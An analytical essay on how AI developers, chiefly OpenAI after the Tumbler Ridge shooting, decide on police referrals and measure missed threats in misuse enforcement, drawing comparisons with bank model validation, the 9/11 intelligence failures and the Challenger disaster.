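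Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks the conflict extends beyond any one department. Marple told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". If Marple is right, moving the decision from one executive to another would do little to reduce the conflict.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

OpenAI explained that its standard for a referral required a "credible and imminent" risk, and that it judged the conversations did not meet it. This explanation does not depend on who made the decision. The attack came eight months later. Under an ordinary meaning of "imminent", an honest reviewer with no interest in publicity could have read the messages in June 2025, found them frightening, and still concluded that the rules did not support a referral.

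Requiring imminence limits referrals to cases in which the police need to act urgently, and it protects people who write about violence without planning to commit it. But the requirement works badly for attacks that develop slowly. A user may reveal a fascination with violence long before choosing a date, and by the time they choose one, they may have stopped discussing violence with the chatbot or, as here, moved to another account.

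After the shooting, OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" in its published policy but said it could apply its criteria flexibly. In practice, it made far more referrals. It counted more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make over 800 in a year, compared with the earlier annual figure of 15 to 30.

User growth can't explain most of the increase in referrals, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in 2025 and 27 times as many would exceed the world's population. Better detection and a larger staff may account for part of it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing messages, and such a group may refer few cases because it reaches few in time. The two figures may also cover slightly different things. Even so, it is hard to believe that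 OpenAI increased its referrals so much without lowering the threshold.

The threshold is therefore the best supported of the three explanations for June 2025. OpenAI gave it as the reason, and the later increase suggests that the company now refers many cases to the police that it would once have kept to itself. But the company's organisation is still relevant, because someone chose the old threshold and decided how to interpret "imminent". If lawyers or public relations staff had pressed for a strict standard, they would have influenced every case, even without attending a meeting about any of them. An inquiry that looked only at who took part in the June decision would miss that influence.

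The increase also does not show that OpenAI now gets these decisions right, because two hundred referrals could include many prevented attacks or hardly any. Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many of the referrals led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats to specific people, or which countries' authorities received them.

OpenAI has also added responses that fall short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Constantin. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with a linked account when it closes their teenager's account over violence. A reviewer who has doubts about a referral no longer has to choose between calling the police and staying silent. These measures might still not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case. According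 to Corley's ruling, the shooter identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, but an alert would have required a linked account and a parent who knew what to do with it.

### What lawyers can protect

The lawyers had reason to be more cautious than the investigators. A referral discloses private conversations to people who can search a home or make an arrest, and the person concerned usually has no chance to explain beforehand.

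To support its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a case in Espírito Santo, a state in Brazil. The authorities there accused a farmer, aged 36, of discussing plans to attack police officers and kill his son, who was eight. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

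The referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what the user had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the meaning of a message such as "then I would go to the station" depends on whether it answers "what happens in the next chapter?" or "what will you do if they come for you?" An investigator who has read the whole exchange may not notice that the version sent to the police leaves out the replies. A lawyer who asks what the police will receive has a good chance of spotting this.

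Legal uncertainty is another reason for a check. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose their users' communications, but allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI tried to use the Act to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, and in December 2026 Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT at all. Since the question was still in dispute then, a lawyer could reasonably have hesitated over disclosure in June 2025, particularly because the police concerned were in another country.

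Investigators can also become too quick to see danger. They spend their days reading the worst conversations on the service, and a missed attack will trouble them far more than a needless police visit to a stranger. Kwon told Bond that members of these teams know they may never stop thinking about some of their decisions. That pressure may well lead them to refer too many cases, and a colleague with different concerns can help balance their judgment.

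Part of the disagreement is about values. Suppose 500 users a year reach the last stage of review, and 5 of them would go on to attack someone. A strict threshold refers 25 users to the police, including 2 of the 5. A looser one refers 300, including 4 of the 5. The looser threshold may prevent two more attacks, but it would also lead to 273 more police inquiries into people who would have harmed nobody. Experience in assessing threats helps an investigator estimate these numbers, but it gives no special authority on whether preventing two attacks justifies 273 inquiries, some of which could end in an arrest or, if armed officers misread the situation, a death.

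This supports giving lawyers a part in the process, but not the last word on whether a threat is real. Whether the company may disclose a conversation, and how much of it, are legal questions, but people trained to assess threats should judge whether a user who has spent several days describing shootings is likely to carry one out. If a lawyer can block a referral without saying whether the objection is to the law or the evidence, a doubt about the evidence can look like a legal objection, and investigators will find it hard to answer.

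### When the law makes the choice

For child sexual abuse material, US law makes much of this decision for companies. An online service that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a service that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces heavy fines. The law doesn't require services to search for such material, so detection remains largely voluntary.

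OpenAI made about 63,000 of these reports a quarter in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 for every referral it counted in the third quarter. The comparison is loose, because the reports go to a clearing house that passes them on to the police, and each usually concerns a single piece of content. But it suggests how differently the two systems work, since reporting abuse material is routine, while in 2025 a case involving one possible shooter could occupy about a dozen employees.

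The people who review OpenAI's reports may disagree with an analyst about whether an image qualifies, but if they agree that it does, they can't lawfully withhold the report because it might embarrass the company. Because of this legal duty, it matters much less which executive the analyst works for.

Marple and others would like companies to have a similar duty to report violent threats. This duty would be harder to apply, because an abusive image is usually illegal in itself, whereas a description of a shooting is usually lawful and may come from a novel, a nightmare or a news story. A company facing fines for every missed threat would have good reason to report anything doubtful. The police would then have to sort through mostly false alarms, like the reviewers who must find 900 dangerous users among 100,900 flagged accounts, but with less context for each one. Violent threats also lack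 an established clearing house like the one for abuse material, so somebody would have to work out which of the world's police forces should receive each report.

A law would also have to define which threats companies must report. If it used OpenAI's wording from 2025, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, OpenAI could have read the same conversations, reached the same conclusion and still complied.

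## Enforcement research and the errors that enforcers cannot see

OpenAI found out how dangerous the Tumbler Ridge user was when she attacked a school. Most enforcement errors never come to light like this. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the user later hurts somebody, the developer's records will still list the user as harmless unless someone connects the attack with a chatbot. If a reviewer bans the novelist in the invented case, the records will list the novelist as a threat that the company dealt with.

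### Outcomes the developer never learns

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome of a case, and the problem arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A judge learns whether a defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases the defendant, so court records can't show how many jailed defendants would have returned.

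Other fields have the same difficulty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes what medical researchers call verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients have the examination that settles the diagnosis. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that in fraud detection, a company eventually learns whether the cases it lets through were honest or fraudulent, but never verifies the cases it blocks.

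An AI developer usually learns even less about its errors than a payment company does. Fraud victims complain about the payments that got through, but a developer rarely hears what happened to the users it took no action against. It gets a label only when its detector flags an account, and that label is a reviewer's opinion, so its records could look much the same whether the detector finds 90% of dangerous users or 20%.

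The gap also makes it hard to judge a policy change. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve. OpenAI can't use its 2025 records to work out how many attacks a looser referral threshold would have prevented, because it doesn't know what most of the users it didn't report went on to do.

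Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. In a hypothetical example, a company randomly assigns 1,000 cases to a lenient reviewer, who bans 100 users, and another 1,000 to a strict reviewer, who bans 300. Of the 900 users the lenient reviewer spares, 30 later commit serious violations. To test a new classifier, a researcher uses it to pick the 200 riskiest of those 900 users, which brings the total to 300 bans. If 21 of the 30 violators are among the 200, the classifier would have missed nine. The strict reviewer also banned 300 users but missed 15 violators among the other 700, so the classifier does better.

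This comparison includes only users whose later behaviour the company could observe. It works for common, visible violations such as spam. Planned attacks are too rare for it to work, since 900 spared users would probably not include one attacker.

### Reading decided cases again

The simplest kind of enforcement research is a second review, in which a researcher judges a random sample of flagged cases without seeing what the first reviewer decided. This measures precision and shows how often reviewers misapply the rules. It can't measure recall, because the sample contains only cases that the detector flagged.

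*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how a good result can mislead. A language model labelled job advertisements that offered remote work, and the labels it applied were almost always right. A researcher who checked only the labelled advertisements would have approved the model without noticing the remote jobs it had missed.

A second review can still find some missed cases if it includes the flags that reviewers dismissed. The invented service with 100 million accounts has 1,000 dangerous users. The detector flags 900 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 45 of those. The detector misses the other 100, half of whom score just below the threshold, in a band of 200,000 accounts. The table shows how much reading it would take to find one missed user in each group, at five minutes an account.

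| Where the missed users are | Accounts | Dangerous users | Accounts read for each one found | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed flags | 100,000 | 45 | 2,200 | 185 |
| Just below the threshold | 200,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 330 |
| All lower scores | 99.7 million | 50 | 2 million | 166,000 |

Dismissed flags are the easiest place to look, so a developer with one spare researcher should probably start there. The researcher would need more than five minutes per account, because the first reviewer had five minutes and missed these users.

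Another check is to have two reviewers judge the same cases separately and count how often they agree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear or that some reviewers need training. But agreement can be almost meaningless when dangerous users are rare. Two reviewers who each picked one account in a hundred at random would agree on 98% of accounts, because both would dismiss nearly all of them. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

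κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random reviewers would score about zero, while perfect agreement scores one.

Even a high kappa shows only that reviewers are consistent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That works if the experts agree because they are right, but people with the same training can make the same mistake, as when two careful reviewers follow the same bad guideline and both ban the novelist.

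Appeals can correct mistaken bans because users know things that reviewers don't. A novelist, for example, can produce a manuscript. But appealed bans aren't a representative sample of all bans, since some innocent users give up or open another account, while some guilty ones appeal because they have nothing to lose. The reversal rate also depends on how willing the appeals team is to overturn bans, so a rate of 3% may mean that the developer bans people carefully or that it is reluctant to admit mistakes.

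Missed cases rarely lead to an appeal, but EU law lets someone who reports illegal content complain if the platform does not act. This helps with public posts, but in a private conversation with a chatbot there is normally nobody besides the user who could report it.

### Searching the accounts nobody flagged

Suppose researchers who want to measure recall read a random sample of 100,000 unflagged accounts in the invented service and find no dangerous users. This would be only weak evidence of high recall, because such a sample would contain 0.1 dangerous users on average and would probably include none.

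They can work out how many dangerous users the result allows for. If a share p of unflagged accounts is dangerous, the chance of finding none in n accounts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a value for p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the upper limit is 3 in 100,000. Among 99.9 million unflagged accounts, up to about 3,000 could therefore be dangerous. Recall could be as low as

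900 / (900 + 3,000) = 23%

The researchers have read for about 8,300 hours, roughly as long as the reviewers need to get through all the flags in the queue. They still can't tell an excellent detector from one that misses three quarters of dangerous users. To estimate the number of missed users to within 20%, they would have to read about 49 million accounts, or half of all accounts on the service.

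*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows how to estimate a filter's recall, the share of toxic comments it finds, more precisely from the same amount of reading. The researchers tested a filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords from a set of 1.7 million, about 100,000 of which were toxic. The filter found a third of the toxic comments. To estimate this share without reading everything, the researchers grouped the remaining comments by another classifier's score and read a few from each group. They then concentrated on the groups that mixed toxic and harmless comments, where further reading would improve the estimate most.

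The best versions of this method, called stratified sampling, needed about half as many human judgements as a simple random sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the result, because people judge every sampled comment and the calculation weights each group correctly. An estimate of the toxic share of unfiltered comments, accurate to within 20%, put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

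About one in 24 comments that passed the filter was toxic, but in the invented service only one unflagged account in a million is dangerous. Stratified sampling still helps there, but only if the researchers make an assumption. Suppose they read half of the 200,000 accounts just below the threshold and find 25 dangerous users. The whole band then probably contains between 40 and 65. This shows that recall is no higher than about 96%, which the random sample could not show.

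The lower limit depends on the other 99.7 million accounts, which the researchers haven't read. If they assume these accounts contain no more dangerous users than the band does, the detector has missed at most 130, and recall is at least 87%. The assumption is reasonable if the classifier's scores are good, but it would fail if, say, the classifier gave low scores to threats in a language it handled badly. Researchers therefore have to read some low-scoring accounts too, especially from groups they have reason to worry about.

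Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe a working system of this kind at Pinterest. A model looks at borderline posts and decides which ones need human review. Pinterest audits a sample of the posts the model passes and records the probability, q, that it would audit each one. A post with a one-in-ten chance of an audit then counts as ten posts. The estimated miss rate is

Σ(1/q) over missed cases ÷ Σ(1/q) over all the real cases found

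By this measure, the model misses about 13% of low-quality borderline posts, while letting 42% of all borderline posts through without routine review.

If researchers read only accounts just below the threshold, the same formula underestimates the miss rate. The 25 dangerous users they find count as 50, so the estimate is 50/950, or about 5%. The true rate is 10%, but the other 50 missed users had no chance of being sampled. Reading a few low-scoring accounts can make the estimate unstable, since one dangerous user in a sample of 50,000 would count as about 2,000. Gao and colleagues limit such extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can also make it too low.

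Pinterest needs these audits for more than measurement. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining a model only on the cases that reach human reviewers can make its blind spots worse. Pinterest also sorts the missed cases by cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a misread image or an ambiguous rule. An AI developer could use the same categories to decide whether a missed threat calls for a better classifier or a clearer policy.

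AI could make large random samples affordable. At 11 cents an account, the AI system that Tsegai and colleagues tested on network alerts could read 10 million unflagged accounts for $1.1 million. If its error rates stayed the same, it would pass human reviewers a little over 100,000 harmless accounts and nearly all of the 10 or so dangerous ones. The reviewers would read about as much as before, with much better results.

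| What the researchers examine | Dangerous users found | Total missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 random unflagged accounts | 0 | 0 to 3,000 | 23% to 100% |
| 100,000 accounts just below the threshold, with the assumption about lower scores | 25 | 40 to 130 | 87% to 96% |
| 10 million random unflagged accounts, which an AI reads first | 10 | 50 to 180 | 83% to 95% |

The last row depends on an AI reader that makes different mistakes from the detector. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training, so Claude might miss the same misuse they do. A model from another company might do better, but Anthropic would have to send it private conversations. People could instead read a small random sample of what the AI dismisses, though the rule of three would again limit what they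 could conclude from it.

### Planted cases and outside tips

A developer can also create cases for which it already knows the right answer. Staff open test accounts and write conversations in which a user appears to plan an attack. If the detector flags 54 of 60 such accounts, its recall on cases like these is probably between 80% and 95%. Sixty planted cases give a narrower range for recall than 100,000 random accounts. Planted cases also test the whole process, since a case may be flagged and then get lost in a queue.

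The result applies only to the kinds of attack the staff imagined. Real users may be vaguer, change the subject for weeks or write in a dialect nobody on the team speaks. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted accounts. Someone has to make sure that no invented threat is reported to the police.

Outsiders can run simple versions of this test. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an account for a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI replied to one within two weeks, without identifying which, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test covered how OpenAI answers reports, not its detectors, and OpenAI could have acted on some reports without replying.

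Developers sometimes learn of real cases independently of their detectors. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data from government agencies in the first half of 2026. A researcher could check whether the company had already flagged each account and what the reviewer had decided. These cases are too few and unusual to give a general estimate of recall, because the police have to take an interest first. But they are some of the most serious a developer will see, and the check takes a few hours.

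### What developers publish about their mistakes

Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and its later transparency pages. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 are those quoted in *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, an article on the programmers' site DEV.

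| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

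Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, perhaps because one faulty automated rule caught thousands of users at once. The appeals team may also have become more lenient, or more of the bans may have been for reasons that users can easily disprove, such as living in an unsupported country. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because they combine bans for misuse with all other bans.

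No one can calculate from Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals how many bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the 11 million users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number could fall outside this range, because the appeals team also makes mistakes. The figures also don't cover dangerous users whom Anthropic never banned.

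Reversal rates on social media are much higher but no easier to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of appealed decisions, and that outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The dispute bodies see only users who care enough to pursue a dispute, in some cases after losing an appeal, so their cases are far from typical.

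OpenAI's transparency hub gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI wrote that internal experts regularly review the work of its human moderators and that human raters periodically check the output of its automated systems. The report describes some enforcement research, or at least quality assurance, but does not give the number of errors the experts and raters found.

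The only accuracy figure in that part of the report is a 42% improvement in a new moderation model's area under the precision-recall curve. This score summarises how precision changes as a lower threshold raises recall, and a perfect model scores 1. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.6 to 0.85. The figure also comes from an internal test set, so it does not measure how many violations OpenAI missed on its services.

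OpenAI's figures for 2025 have other limits. They cover only the EU, and OpenAI counts two actions against the same piece of content separately and records warnings as suspensions of service. The counts of successful complaints and actions don't correspond, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful rate.

The Digital Services Act was vague about what companies had to measure. It requires "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation and, taken literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Wei and colleagues point out that their keyword filter missed two-thirds of the toxic comments but was still almost 95% accurate, because most comments were harmless. In the invented service, a detector that flagged nobody would be 99.999% accurate.

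The reporting templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly fix this. Since July 2025, services have had to report precision and recall as well as accuracy for each type of automated system, and to count how many complaints led them to reverse a decision. But under the instructions, services must report recall "for automatically removed content", which is odd because recall depends on the content that a system failed to remove. The instructions also don't specify how to sample that content or who should judge it.

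OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their completed templates as separate files. Readers would learn little about planned violence from even a precise recall figure in one of them. Anthropic's report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, and the company notes that the format does not always suit such a service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, and that the stricter duties, which include reporting twice a year, start in January 2027. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and how far it applies to ordinary conversations is unsettled.

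### Whether enforcers should measure their own errors

A team that sets its own thresholds has reasons not to look for what it missed. Suppose the detection team in the invented service reads accounts just below its threshold and finds 25 dangerous users. This work may save lives, but it raises the team's known misses from zero to 25, and an executive who sees the monthly figures may conclude that detection is getting worse. Nobody would have criticised the team if it had spent the time on its queue of urgent cases instead.

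The team can also report precision and leave out recall, or plant only the kinds of threat that its classifier already catches. When a case is ambiguous, the team can decide that the user was harmless, so the case no longer counts as a miss. Someone who gains nothing from a good score is more likely to make these choices fairly. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team would not automatically qualify, since it works closely with the enforcers to build safeguards.

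An outside team has different weaknesses. It may not know that a strange phrase is a quotation from a video game, or that a certain kind of fraud always begins with an innocent question. If it disagrees with the enforcers about 40 cases, it will be wrong about some of them. It may also be unable to see the evidence, because the developer controls who can read the conversations.

A research team inside the developer could get access more easily, but there are good reasons to restrict that access. Anyone who reads 100,000 random accounts is reading private conversations, nearly all of them from people who have done nothing wrong. These people may have written about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. Every extra team with access increases the risk of a leak. Enforcement staff already have clearance for this work, which is a practical reason to let them do at least some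 of the reading.

Pinterest's example shows that people can measure their own system credibly. Most of the researchers who reported its miss rate work for the company and helped to build the model. The company sampled posts for audit using recorded probabilities, so nobody could pick the easy ones afterwards, which left less room for wishful thinking. But Pinterest was measuring low-quality posts, and a team that had just overlooked a possible killer would find it harder to be objective.

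### How banks check their models

Banks have dealt with this conflict for decades. They use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to spot money laundering, and the people who build a model would like it to pass inspection. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with another bank regulator, set out how to validate a model:

1. Check the design, including the data and the assumptions behind it.
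2. Monitor the model in use, and compare its results with those of alternative models.
3. Compare its predictions with what actually happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, but 300 do. The validators would ask whether the economy had changed or the model was wrong from the start, and the bank might have to adjust or rebuild the model. The regulators wanted banks to review each model at least once a year.

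Validation was generally a job for staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The regulators accepted that developers and users might do some of the work best, but an independent party then had to review that work critically and carry out further checks. The aim was "effective challenge", which depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

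US regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But it puts less emphasis on who reports to whom. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

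That change is some evidence against insisting on a separate department, since the regulators say the new guidance reflects 15 years of supervisory experience. But they published no comparison of banks with different structures, and they also wanted to tailor the guidance to each bank's size and risks. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a classifier built from a large language model, even at a bank. The regulators plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

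Banks also have an easier task than AI developers. Like developers, they have selective labels, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. But they learn what happened to every loan they made, and defaults are common enough to count. A developer that wants to compare predictions with outcomes has to search for the outcomes, so it matters more who decides where to search.

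The 2011 arrangement for sharing the work would suit that search well. A researcher outside the enforcement team's reporting line could choose the sample, define in advance what counts as a dangerous user, and hide earlier decisions from the people reading the accounts. Enforcement staff would read most of the accounts, and the researcher would reread a random tenth. For the sample of 100,000 accounts just below the threshold, the researcher would see 10,000 private histories instead of 100,000. A few planted cases in the sample would show whether the staff were reading carefully.

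The researcher would also need what bank regulators call standing. If the sample includes 25 dangerous users whom the detector missed, someone with authority over the threshold should have to lower it or explain in writing why they won't.

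## Gaps between separate teams and ways to close them

A researcher who finds 25 dangerous users among the unflagged accounts still has to report them to someone who can ban them. Even when everyone is competent and honest, evidence can go missing at every handoff, or the case can stall because each team thinks the other is dealing with it. AI developers publish little about their handoffs, so the best-documented examples come from US counterterrorism and the Space Shuttle.

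### Facts without the suspicion

In the invented case, the reviewer writes a note for the investigator, who later writes another for whoever decides on a referral. If each note has a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has about a 66% chance of remaining after four handoffs. Hunches are probably lost first, because people don't like to write down what they can't prove.

In August 2001, an FBI agent in Minneapolis was investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The agent suspected that Moussaoui was planning a hijacking. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, describes how the FBI sent other agencies a summary of the case a week before the attacks of 11 September. The summary left out the agent's suspicion but included a comment from the Federal Aviation Administration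 (FAA) that people from the Middle East often attended US flight schools. A supervisor in Minneapolis saw the gaps and sent the agent to the local FAA office to fill them in person, but the FAA seems to have taken no action.

The agencies that read the summary learned what Moussaoui had done, but not how the person who knew the case best interpreted it. A reviewer's note on the novelist could likewise list the flagged messages but leave out the reviewer's unease.

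### The wall inside the FBI

The FBI had a good reason to keep intelligence work apart from criminal investigation. Since 1978, a special court has approved surveillance of suspected foreign agents under different rules from ordinary criminal warrants, and prosecutors were not supposed to use this court to avoid the ordinary rules. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves*, the attorney general issued procedures in 1995 that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors but controlled how it did so.

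FBI staff misunderstood the procedures almost immediately. The procedures covered only what agents told prosecutors, but agents came to believe they could not share intelligence even with criminal investigators on their own squad. A deputy director warned that sharing too much could damage an agent's career. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that staff were not sharing information as intended, yet the problem continued.

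It affected the search for Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. The CIA had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, but had not told the FBI. On 11 June 2001, analysts from both agencies met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole. An FBI analyst showed the agents photographs of a meeting that Mihdhar had attended in Malaysia. She had also read intelligence reports that would have interested the agents, but believed she wasn't allowed to share them.

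The CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa and knew that one of Mihdhar's companions had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him about either, and he didn't mention them. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything useful. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

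By late August, FBI analysts had realised that Mihdhar was probably in the country. They asked the New York office to find him but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. An experienced criminal investigator on the Cole case wanted to join the search. An analyst refused because of the wall, although the rules would have allowed it. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

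Nobody had been following the case from beginning to end. The 9/11 Commission found that when the trail went cold in January 2000, the CIA officer responsible moved on to other work. In March, several people opened a cable reporting the companion's flight to Los Angeles, but none of them acted. A senior CIA official told the inquiry that everyone involved was responsible. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for a patient without an attending physician to make them work as a team. An AI developer can leave a similar gap after a ban if nobody is responsible for checking whether the user has opened another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

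People disagreed about how much the wall contributed to this. John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time of the attacks, called it "the single greatest structural cause for Sept. 11", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence 'Wall'*. The inquiry's staff thought that blaming the 1995 procedures was an "erroneous oversimplification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' report on a staff study that the government had kept secret for years. Their objection is reasonable, since procedures for the FBI and prosecutors can't explain why a CIA analyst kept quiet. The 9/11 Commission also doubted that putting Mihdhar and his companion on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks.

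The comparison with an AI developer is weak because the CIA and the FBI had different legal powers and their own secrets to protect, whereas a chief executive can order two teams to share a database. The inquiry also worked backwards from a catastrophe, so it could pick out the few clues that mattered from thousands that didn't. It didn't count the cases that agencies had passed on successfully, or the abuses that the separation had prevented.

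But staff at an AI developer could also come to apply a narrow rule too broadly. Suppose a company forbids its researchers from seeing users' names. Reviewers who half remember the rule, and who have heard of a colleague getting into trouble over privacy, may stop discussing any case with a researcher. Managers might not find out for years, because there would be no record of the conversations the reviewers avoided.

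### Structural secrecy at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different problem in the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan calls it structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can conceal how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

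The problem at NASA was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers first found such damage in 1981, decided that it was acceptable, and accepted more of it on later flights. Before each launch, the boosters had to pass four levels of review, the last involving about 150 people. But reviewers at every level relied on analysis from the group that worked on the boosters. When reviewers found a fault, the group dealt with it before the next level, so the group's original judgement gained support as the review went on.

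NASA's safety offices were no better placed to object, because they got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected so rarely that it noticed few problems NASA's engineers hadn't already called serious.

*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes the conference call the night before the launch, which linked 34 people at three sites. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold weather forecast for the morning. Midway through, the Thiokol group left the call to confer, and four managers reversed the advice without the engineers. When the group rejoined, a NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

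People at the other two sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that many people at those sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. No one had told a safety representative about the call.

A misuse case can go wrong when one team sends another only its conclusion. "Investigations does not recommend a referral" could mean that all six investigators thought the user harmless, or that two were alarmed but failed to persuade the other four. An executive would probably want to know which. Adding the number who disagreed and their reasons takes very little effort.

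The Shuttle is also an imperfect comparison, because engineers can test a seal in a laboratory but nobody can test what a user intends. Vaughan gives pressure to keep to the launch schedule and the gradual acceptance of damage as much weight as organizational structure, so a different structure might not have saved the crew.

Neither NASA's safety staff nor the FBI's investigators could get the evidence they needed. NASA's staff also had too little independence, while the FBI's investigators had too many barriers between them. Enforcement researchers who see only the enforcement team's case notes would be in much the same position as NASA's safety offices, even if they looked independent on an organisation chart.

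### Should one reviewer be enough to act?

When two teams examine the same case, the company has to decide whether both must agree before anyone acts. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations in which every level must approve a project with organisations in which any one unit can approve it. Decision-makers in both sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and the structure affects how their mistakes combine.

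Suppose two reviewers each act on 90% of real threats and 10% of harmless cases, and make mistakes independently. If both must agree, they act on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real threats and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless cases. If either can act alone, they miss a threat only when both miss it, so they act on 99% of real threats, but also on 19% of harmless cases. A company could instead ask a third, equally good reviewer to settle disagreements.

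| Rule | Real threats acted on | Harmless cases acted on | Real threats, if half the verdicts are shared | Harmless cases, if half the verdicts are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% | 85.5% | 5.5% |
| Either can act | 99% | 19% | 94.5% | 14.5% |
| A third settles disagreements | 97.2% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 6.4% |

Letting either reviewer act, instead of requiring both to agree, catches 18 more of every 100 real threats but also leads to action in 18 more of every 100 harmless cases. If harmless cases outnumber real threats by 99 to 1, the company acts on 99 more harmless cases for each extra threat it catches. The change is then worthwhile only if missing a threat is more than 99 times as bad as acting on a harmless case.

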